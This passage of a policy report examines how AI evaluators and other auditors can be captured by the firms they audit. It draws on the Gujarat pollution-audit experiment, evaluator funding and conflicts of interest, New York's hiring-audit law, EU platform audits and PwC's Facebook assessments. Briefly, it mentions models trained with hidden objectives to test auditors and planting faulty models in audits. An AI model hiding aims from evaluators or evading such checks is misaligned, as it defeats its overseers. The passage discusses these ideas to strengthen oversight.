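Faveri and colleagues expect a similar race among the organisations that train and certify AI auditors, which would compete to do it cheaply and quickly. If the law required only that auditors have a credential, they could choose one that is easy to get. Faveri and colleagues therefore want governments to set minimum requirements for training and credentials.

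The public register that Raji and colleagues recommend would reveal unfavorable reports that a company had withheld, but not which strict auditors it had considered and not hired.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to prevent capture comes from Indian factories. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit from an auditor they choose and pay. The rules look strict on paper. Auditors must have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify auditors who file inaccurate reports.

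Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit. Doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly $800. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have these audits. They left about half, chosen at random, under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

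- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditor about $900 from a central fund, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

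Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, presumably because much lower ones would have been more likely to attract the regulator's attention. The new system cut false passes by 80 percent, to about 6 percent of readings.

Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore seems to have come from better incentives rather than better auditors. This is encouraging for AI, where better auditors may not be available.

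The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower, about a fifth of the typical variation in readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit and can have their electricity cut off. A frontier developer in Illinois risks much less, since the state can fine it up to $3 million but can't shut it down over a bad audit.

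Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, and they explain why each change depends on the others. If nobody re-checks the readings, a plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor. If plants still choose their auditors, re-checks do little, because a reputation for leniency still brings in clients. If an assigned auditor's fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, the auditor may skip the measurements.

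The old system already had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and the threat of disqualification, all of which people often recommend for AI audits. These safeguards didn't produce honest reports while each plant could still pick and pay its auditor.

### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other industries, and frontier AI differs from factory pollution in relevant ways. The trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. If a regulator randomly matched five evaluators with five frontier developers each year, an evaluator could expect to return to the same developer about once every five years, so each would still have some reason to keep the other happy. Random matching might also be hard to run fairly. An evaluator who studies biological weapons can't replace one who looks for hidden aims in models, and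 there may be only one or two qualified candidates for some tasks.

AI audits are also harder to re-check than pollution audits. Gujarat's engineers measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same technology as the auditors, so they could tell when an auditor was wrong. No instrument can measure whether a model has dangerous aims. Two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions, and a regulator that paid for accuracy wouldn't know which one to pay. The regulator could still re-check simpler matters, for example by rerunning a sample of tests or confirming that a monitoring system was switched on.

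Testing auditors with planted faults might work better for AI than for pollution. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman, who proposes that an employer secretly change something and see whether the inspector reports it. Researchers have already trained hidden objectives into models to see whether teams of auditors could find them. A regulator could occasionally slip a model with a planted fault into an audit and judge the auditor by the result. This would require the developer's help, and an auditor who is good at finding planted faults might still miss natural ones, but it would expose an auditor who had barely looked.

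The trial also left open who should pay, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves. A permanent scheme needs funding every year. It also has to make companies submit to audits, and the new system in Gujarat was no better at this than the old one. About three in ten plants filed no report in a typical year, although the legal penalty was closure.

### Who pays today's evaluators

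METR and Apollo Research have taken nearly opposite approaches to payment.

METR says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Most of its funding comes from donations by individuals and by foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. It also lists Britain's AI Security Institute as a supporter and has a small contract with the European AI Office.

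METR now refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers as well, though its policy was once looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder was open to such gifts if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of METR's funding.

METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies, and Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell. Gyges argues that refusing cash while accepting millions of dollars' worth of tokens may be ethically reasonable but doesn't make METR independent. METR's six-day investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of tokens.

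The tokens could influence METR without readers of its reports noticing. METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company could punish a harsh report by cutting off the tokens for research while still supplying them for official evaluations. METR could replace some of the tokens by paying the normal price for publicly available models, though it would have less to spend on other work. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. The need for permission therefore probably threatens METR's independence more than the value of the tokens does.

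According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, at least until the field develops better ways to fund evaluators. It won't accept fees that depend on the result, or grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation can't take part in evaluating it.

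These rules stop a developer from buying a particular verdict, but not from quietly hiring a different auditor next time. However, fees help auditors hire enough people to do the work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations inside developers "may not amount to much" if the evaluators have too few resources, too little access or no influence on decisions.

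Neither way of funding has stopped METR or Apollo from publicly criticising developers they work with. METR criticised Anthropic over its risk report, and Apollo criticised OpenAI for narrowing its pilot.

### Donors with stakes in AI companies

An evaluator that refuses AI companies' money may still receive money from their investors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how this happens among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of these charities belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its donations and spends heavily on reducing risks from AI.

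Gyges claims that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that a charity called Coefficient Giving had funded the programme. According to Gyges, Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. METR's funding page names neither RAND nor Coefficient, but it lists "many others" among METR's supporters, so it neither confirms the grant nor rules it out.

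Even if the money did come this way, it isn't obvious what the donors would want. An investor might want a report that keeps Anthropic's share price high, while someone who gives to evaluators out of fear of AI might prefer an alarming one.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have faulted some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism. These ties raise the suspicion that the evaluators are too soft on the companies and too worried about the technology. Evaluators could have both biases at once, and the two wouldn't necessarily cancel out. Donors who worry mostly about catastrophes may also underfund research on more common harms, such as discrimination.

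Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel about an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures" if a charity with similar ties to BP and Shell had funded it. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy sets a demanding test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks the field's finances could fail this test regardless of anyone's intentions. This is a fair argument about public trust, but it doesn't show that any particular finding was wrong, and Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that it does.

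### Staff who move between the two sides

Some of the auditors' staff have closer ties to the companies than the auditors' donors do. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

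In a second post, Bak-Coleman gives more examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, where he contributed to a report that assessed OpenAI and other developers. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its published safety assessment of GPT-4o, then co-wrote a report for Transluce that evaluated the same model. When METR assessed Anthropic shortly before the company sold shares to the public, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

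It matters whether people are moving from developers to auditors or the other way. Someone who has left a developer may still have friends or shares there, but also knows how the company works and where its problems are likely to be. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models, and that the research community has always been small.

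An evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a more direct reason to please it. If the developer pays much better than the evaluator's current employer, the prospect of a job can influence an evaluation in the same way as a fee, even if that employer accepts no money from companies. This can happen even if the evaluator has never visited the developer's offices or made friends there.

### The rules evaluators have written for themselves

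The AI Evaluator Forum published its minimum conditions for outside evaluations, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, founded the forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers specific conflicts.

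Bak-Coleman tests the checklist on an invented case. A man who co-founded an AI company with his sister gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluator. Their father, who invested in the company, runs a charity that funds the evaluator. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the ones he gave up. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this.

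The checklist's employment question covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, so METR could truthfully answer "No" about the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed those discussions in its own assessment, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them, but the question did not require it to, and a less scrupulous auditor could have kept quiet. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats any competing interest from the 48 months before a paper's submission as relevant.

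AEF-1 also requires an evaluator to disclose whether a competitor of the company it is evaluating owns shares in it, but doesn't expressly forbid that competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, Goodfire might be too hard on OpenAI, or OpenAI's secrets might reach Anthropic.

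The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators, published in September 2026, before Bak-Coleman's posts, addresses some of this criticism. The forum asks that no frontier company, whether the one under evaluation or a competitor, own or govern an embedded evaluator. It rules out any payment that depends on the findings. It also wants developers to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, so that an unusually lenient one would stand out.

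The letter also recognises the funding dilemma. It calls for "funding mechanisms" that would leave evaluators confident of keeping their funding after an unflattering report, but doesn't say where the money should come from. It addresses job offers and donors with stakes in AI companies only through a general request to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.

The letter's signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but no developer has to follow it. The forum wants such conditions written into formal standards and enforced. It would be better for an outside body to write those standards, since evaluators have an interest in how strict the rules on their own independence are.

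Bak-Coleman mentions a rule from medicine that would be easy to copy. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write guidelines, a panel member with ties to an affected company may discuss the relevant recommendations but may not vote on them. In a small field, an evaluator could similarly draw on the knowledge of people with recent ties to a developer by letting them help gather evidence, while giving them no say in the verdict.

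### Comparing the ways to pay

Reformers have proposed many ways to reduce a company's influence over its auditor. The table lists the main ones. It also includes re-checks because they were part of the reform package in Gujarat.

| Remedy | What it would cure | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy on developers | An auditor's dependence on one client's fees | Lobbying over the size of the levy and how to spend it |
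| Voluntary pooled fund | A single company's power to cut off its critic | The companies' joint power to stop paying |
| Assignment by a regulator | Opinion shopping | Hopes of a job; pressure on the regulator |
| Public grants | Shortage of auditors; reliance on company money | Dependence on politicians and yearly budgets |
| Rotation | Overfamiliarity between auditor and client | The company's choice of the next auditor |
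| Liability for bad audits | Profit from careless work | Disasters too expensive for any auditor to pay for |
| Re-checks of a sample | False or lazy reports | Questions with no reliable test |

Frontier developers could afford a levy. Even $60 million a year, roughly the cost of studying one developer continuously at METR's rate, would be less than a third of what Anthropic already expects to invest in evaluation capacity. The main change would be that the government, rather than Anthropic, would decide who received the money. The risk is that developers would bargain with the government over the levy, as the drug industry does with the FDA over its fees every five years. A legislature could reduce the bargaining by setting the levy with a formula in law, based for instance on a developer's revenue.

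A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and small to support the field, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, would bring them together and provide the first money. A single company couldn't cut off funding to an evaluator it disliked, but if all of them found the evaluators too strict, the fund could shrink or change its policy.

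The Federation of American Scientists' proposal comes closest to the Gujarat system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and act as a neutral intermediary, assigning auditors to audits. Unlike the Gujarat factories, developers could opt out of the fees, and those that most need a strict audit have the most reason to opt out.

The Federation of American Scientists favors private auditors under federal oversight partly because, it says, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too, and an administration that wanted to help the industry might press it to assign lenient auditors. Requiring it to choose at random from a list of qualified auditors would make this harder, though someone would still have to decide who goes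 on the list.

Assignment works better when there are more auditors, which may be the best argument for public grants. Faveri and colleagues suggest that governments pay for auditors' training or support organisations that develop courses. Grants could also pay for work that no developer wants to commission. METR already gets some public money, but a legislature can cut a grant as easily as a company can end a contract.

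The case for making companies change auditors regularly seems weaker after Gujarat, where a plant had to switch every three years but could choose another lenient auditor. Rotation would do more good if a regulator chose the replacement, though a new team might still need months to understand a frontier developer's systems. Congress considered compulsory rotation for accountants in 2002. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, supported it, but the final law left it out. Anyone who writes similar rules for AI will also have to consider the big accountancies, which already audit online platforms under EU law.

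Liability would punish auditors directly. *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, recommends making professional indemnity insurance compulsory once insurers are ready to offer it. Insurers could charge careless auditors more, which would make leniency expensive. But a small evaluator might not be able to afford the premiums, and no small evaluator could pay for a catastrophe. If METR had missed a fault that caused $10 billion of damage, its recent $71 million in funding commitments would cover less than 1 percent of it.

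Liability could also make auditors so cautious that they reach no clear conclusions. A legislature could make auditors liable and still give them the legal protection that Brundage and colleagues want for those who act in good faith. It could stop developers from suing over an honest but unfavorable report, while letting injured people sue an auditor who gave a dangerous system a clean report without properly examining it.

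Curi reports that Elon Musk has suggested avoiding the payment problem by having American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals have the money and expertise, and no wish to please the company they examine. But they might exaggerate its faults, use the review to learn its secrets, or agree to treat each other leniently.

The results from Gujarat suggest combining a levy, assignment and re-checks, since each covers a weakness in the others. A developer could still sway an auditor by offering a job. The usual answer is a waiting period, such as the 12 months California considered for its auditors and then dropped. But a year's ban from some of the best-paid jobs in the field would discourage people from becoming auditors, and there are already too few. The levy could pay former auditors during the waiting period, which would cost more but keep the work attractive.

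## What happened where audits were required

Illinois won't require its first audits of frontier developers until 2028, but governments have been ordering audits of other technology for years. New York City requires them for hiring software, and the European Union requires them for the largest online platforms. The FTC has required Facebook to undergo them since 2012. Specialist firms did most of the audits in New York, while huge accounting firms audited Facebook and other platforms. If auditors' lack of resources were the main problem, as AI Now's objection implies, the accounting firms should have done better.

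### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must also publish the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023.

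The audit itself is mostly arithmetic. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then compares the groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, the selection rates are 30 percent and 21 percent, and the impact ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.7. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and deserves a closer look. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law covers sex, race and combinations of the two, but not age or disability.

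Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, unless another law stops it. The drafters expected that once the figures were public, applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would put pressure on the companies that sell them.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to half an hour on each employer. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

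The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have put the audit where the students couldn't find it. The sample also consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about other employers, such as those that hire warehouse workers. The biggest difficulty is that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

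The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a program's score more weight than anything else therefore needs an audit, but one that uses the same program and says the interview counts for slightly more does not. An outsider can't tell whether the second employer is telling the truth. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't find an audit and so can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

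Of the 26 employers that replied when contacted, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. That might be a success for the law, although people reviewing applications by hand can also discriminate, and no law requires employers to audit them.

Industry helped create the loophole. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, read the 46 public comments on the final round of rules. Civil-society groups asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it. People who knew how the law was drafted told the researchers that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the law.

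### Why an employer might hide an audit

An employer that has paid for an audit may still have good reason not to publish it. A ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency to bring a discrimination case. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, which for a single continuing violation comes to

$1,500 × 365 = $547,500 a year.

A large discrimination case could cost far more. Because the city relied on complaints for enforcement, it was also less likely to fine the employer than the figure suggests. Wright and colleagues suspect that some lawyers told their clients to keep quiet.

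The published results fit this suspicion. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. But people in the audit business interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many of the tools on sale, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the results. One employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

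Even if the auditors in these cases did honest and competent work, the public still got a misleading picture because employers could withhold bad results. More funding for the auditors would have made no difference, but requiring them to file every report with the city would have helped a lot.

### What the auditors struggled with

*Auditing Work* is also based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most thought the law was well meant but ineffective. They said the calculations were straightforward but the data was hard to get.

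Most employers rent their hiring software from a vendor, which often holds the data an auditor needs. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not a vendor in another state, so the law puts no duty on vendors. Some vendors refused to share data, and their confidentiality agreements with employers also made it harder to get. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get enough data for a proper audit.

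*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some employers had no record of applicants' race or sex, and auditors described people guessing them from names, which the rules prohibit. One client had no gender data and assumed that half its applicants were women because about half of Americans are.

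The auditors also disagreed about what made them independent. Many worked for companies they already knew. Some advised clients on fixing the problems they found, while others thought an auditor must never do that. According to the interviews, some of the first audits were done inside the employer's organisation, on the reasoning that a different department counted as independent. Two participants who helped companies prepare for audits, but refused to call themselves auditors, said that wider advice on responsible AI paid better than helping with an audit alone.

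Like METR's investigators at OpenAI, these auditors lacked legal power, which a bigger budget would not have given them. Giving them a legal right to the data would have cost the city very little, but the city probably couldn't have required vendors outside the city to comply without help from the state or Congress.

### What the published audits were worth

More audits were available by November 2024. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting all they could find, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Eleven auditors wrote the reports, and more than half came from three specialist firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI. The researchers found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to handle job applications.

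Fifty-three percent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, which counts against the idea that employers publish only flattering results. But a single audit can contain many ratios, some for small groups, which makes at least one low ratio more likely.

Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were black and the tool rejected them all, it selected 45 of 150 black applicants, or 30 percent, and the ratio is 0.6. If it selected all 50 instead, the ratio is about 1.27. Readers who see only the published 0.9 can't tell which group the tool favored.

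Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to one group, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28 percent could still have been below 0.8.

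Some audits barely examined the tool. The law lets an auditor use "test data" when there isn't enough real data, and 16 percent of the reports did so. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to be similar across groups, so such an audit shows little about whether the tool is biased. Other audits pooled data from several employers that used the same tool, so an employer could post an audit that contained little or none of its own hiring data.

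Auditors don't need much money to avoid inventing scores, and more funding wouldn't let them make applicants state their race. Stricter rules on data would have prevented the worst of these audits and could also have stopped the overclaiming that Gerchick and colleagues found. For example, one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't appear to include the number of applicants in each group.

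### The city's own enforcement

New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

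The department mainly waited for complaints, which was a poor way to enforce this law because a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether an employer used a hiring tool, let alone how much weight the employer gave the result. Even people who wanted to complain had trouble doing so. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent never reached the department.

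A shortage of money may explain some of this, but the department also did not follow its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, which could have advised it on possible violations. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and asking companies to demonstrate their tools.

The city has also put more money into enforcement. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decisions, and WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. A tougher department could make more employers post audits. But it would still have to prove that a hiring tool falls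 within the law, and it couldn't punish an employer under Local Law 144 for using a biased tool with a valid audit.

In *Code & conduct*, Groves (2024) concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a system of audits that made hiring fairer. Groves also credits it with modest successes. It gave auditors a standard test, and some companies began to take more care over their use of AI generally. One interviewee compared the law to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but makes the later ones better. That comparison seems fair as long as legislators design later laws differently.

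### Europe's audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids several of New York's mistakes. The European Commission designates which platforms and search engines count as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a platform can't decide for itself that the law doesn't apply to it. Article 37 requires each designated platform or search engine to pay for an independent audit every year, give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and answer the auditor's questions.

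*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor must judge, with "a reasonable level of assurance", whether the platform complies with all its duties under the Act. In accounting, this phrase means high confidence but not certainty. The Act, as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), allows the verdict to be positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor who gives anything less than a positive verdict must recommend specific changes and a timetable for them.

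Large accountancies did much of the work in the first round of audits under the Digital Services Act, which were published in late 2024. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) also lists EY's audit reports on Google Search and Pinterest. These firms have thousands of staff and long experience of examining companies that would prefer to keep things private. At the time of the interviews for *Auditing Work*, the big consultancies that offered audits under the Act weren't doing any under New York's law.

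The platforms produced the required reports, which is a better result than New York's. The public versions leave out confidential material, so readers can't check everything behind a verdict, but they can find the audit and see who did it. The results differ more because of how each law determines who needs an audit than because of how much money the auditors had.

### Precise duties and vague ones

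Auditors must answer some questions under the Digital Services Act that are easy and others that may have no agreed answer. An easy one is whether a platform that recommends videos or posts offers users at least one option that isn't based on profiling them, as the Act requires. An auditor can open the app, look for the option, and test whether the recommendations still depend on the user's history.

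A platform must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", a term whose vagueness worried AI Now. If the platform writes a 100-page assessment of how its recommendations affect teenagers, two honest auditors could disagree about whether that is enough. One might check that the platform followed a sensible procedure, while the other might study what teenagers see and conclude that the assessment missed the main danger. The second audit would cost more, and the platform, which pays for the audit, would probably like it less.

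The Commission tried to give auditors more guidance. Hartmann and colleagues describe a draft of its rules, which told auditors to consider three kinds of risk taken from financial auditing:

- inherent risk, that the platform will break a rule because of the nature of its business;
- control risk, that the platform's own checks will fail to catch the breach;
- detection risk, that the auditor will miss it too.

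An auditor might rate the inherent risk of harm as high for a video app popular with children, and so do more tests. This is a sensible way to decide where to look, but the auditor still doesn't know how much harm is acceptable or how good a risk assessment has to be. EY and KPMG can afford experts on child psychology, but hiring them doesn't settle what the law requires.

It is also unclear how independent the auditors are. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result, and it bars firms that have recently done other work for the platform on the matters under audit. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. The fee for one such audit is small for a large accounting firm, but the platform may also be a valuable client for the firm's other services.

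### What the European Commission found for itself

The Commission opened investigations into X in December 2023, TikTok in February 2024 and Meta that April, all before the first audit reports became public. It can demand documents, inspect premises and fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

In October 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. It also thought that Facebook and Instagram made it unnecessarily difficult for users to report illegal content. In December it fined X €120 million, partly because its blue ticks misled users about whether X had verified who was behind an account. In February 2026 it told TikTok that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay appeared to break the law, and that the company had not properly assessed how they might harm users.

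A Commission finding doesn't prove the auditor missed a fault, because the auditor may have criticised the platform on the same point. But the accusation over endless scrolling shows how much the vague duties depend on someone with the authority to interpret them. An auditor can say a risk assessment looks inadequate, but the platform can reply that nobody has defined an adequate one. The Commission can decide the question, subject to the courts, and impose a fine.

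The audits repeat every year, so the platforms in the first round owed further reports in 2025 and 2026. In later rounds, auditors can check whether a platform carried out earlier recommendations. If an auditor repeats the same criticism three years running and nothing happens, the problem probably lies with the platform or the Commission, and better-funded auditors would not fix it.

### PwC and Facebook

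Facebook underwent years of compulsory assessments before the Digital Services Act existed. In a settlement with the FTC, it agreed to have an outside firm assess its privacy practices every two years. It used PwC, one of the world's largest accounting firms.

PwC's report for the two years to 11 February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information, according to EPIC (2018), which obtained a redacted copy through a records request. From 2014 to 2016, during parts of both this assessment period and the previous one, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica collected data on Facebook users without their permission. EPIC's *FOIA Cases* estimates that this affected as many as 87 million people.

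Facebook had known about the problem since 2015, but the public version of the report doesn't make clear whether the company told PwC. If it did, PwC's favourable verdict is much harder to defend. Otherwise, PwC could perhaps have found the problem by examining how outside apps used the data they obtained from Facebook, which was one of the obvious dangers to users' privacy.

PwC checked whether Facebook's privacy controls worked as the company's managers had described them, which helps explain the verdict. It based its opinion on "the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", as quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. If the managers' description left out a serious weakness, the controls could all work as described while data leaked. Similarly, auditors under the Illinois law will check developers against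 frameworks that the developers wrote.

The FTC could have asked harder questions about the reports it received, but it reopened its privacy investigation of Facebook only in response to press coverage of Cambridge Analytica in March 2018. PwC's next report, for 2017 to 2019, was much more critical. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, the report found that Facebook had mismanaged privacy training and had not properly vetted new products and features.

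The auditor and the payer were the same as before, and PwC had not since gained the resources to assess a large company. The public scandal and the federal investigation were new, and may have made PwC stricter, given it better evidence, or both. Either way, PwC reported serious faults only after outsiders had exposed the company.

In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for its conduct and imposed a new order that changed the assessments. PwC paid none of the fine. According to the FTC's announcement, the assessor must gather and test its own evidence and may not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers say. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Both changes address weaknesses in the old arrangement without giving the assessor more money.

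Facebook also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board and a privacy programme covering ten areas, and Mark Zuckerberg has to certify the company's compliance every quarter, according to MLex's *Facebook’s comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. The first independent assessment under the new order found gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy improvements. An assessor working under better rules was evidently willing to criticise the company without another scandal of the same size, though the company was also under much closer scrutiny than before.

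### How much the auditors' resources explain

The accountancies did not do noticeably better than New York's specialist auditors. PwC had far more money and staff than any of them, yet it gave a favourable report on Facebook during one of the industry's best-known privacy failures. More than their size, the specialists' main difficulties were that employers could exempt themselves, vendors could refuse to provide data, and the city hardly checked. The European audits show that wealthy auditors will produce reports when platforms have a clear duty to hire them, but it is less certain how much those reports have changed what platforms do.

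These regimes differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of the auditor's budget. Their auditors also did fairly familiar work, such as comparing selection rates or checking a company's controls. A frontier developer's auditor may need expensive computing time and rare skills, so a shortage of money could do more damage than it did in New York. But a legislator who funded that auditor well but otherwise copied Facebook's first order would repeat an arrangement that has already failed.

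| | Local Law 144, New York City | Digital Services Act, EU | Facebook's first FTC order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's means | Mostly specialist firms | Often large accountancies, such as EY and KPMG | PwC, a very large accountancy |
| Payer | Employer or software vendor | Platform | Facebook |
| Standard | A fixed calculation with no pass mark | All duties under the Act, some precise and some vague | The privacy programme described by Facebook's managers |
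| Enforcement | Mainly complaints to a city department; fines of up to $1,500 a day | Commission investigations; fines of up to 6 percent of turnover | FTC investigation, reopened after the scandal |
| Outcome | 18 of 391 employers had posted audits in late 2023 | Regular reports, with the Commission investigating separately | A favourable report despite Cambridge Analytica, then a $5 billion fine |

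## Whether audits displace stronger rules or lead to them

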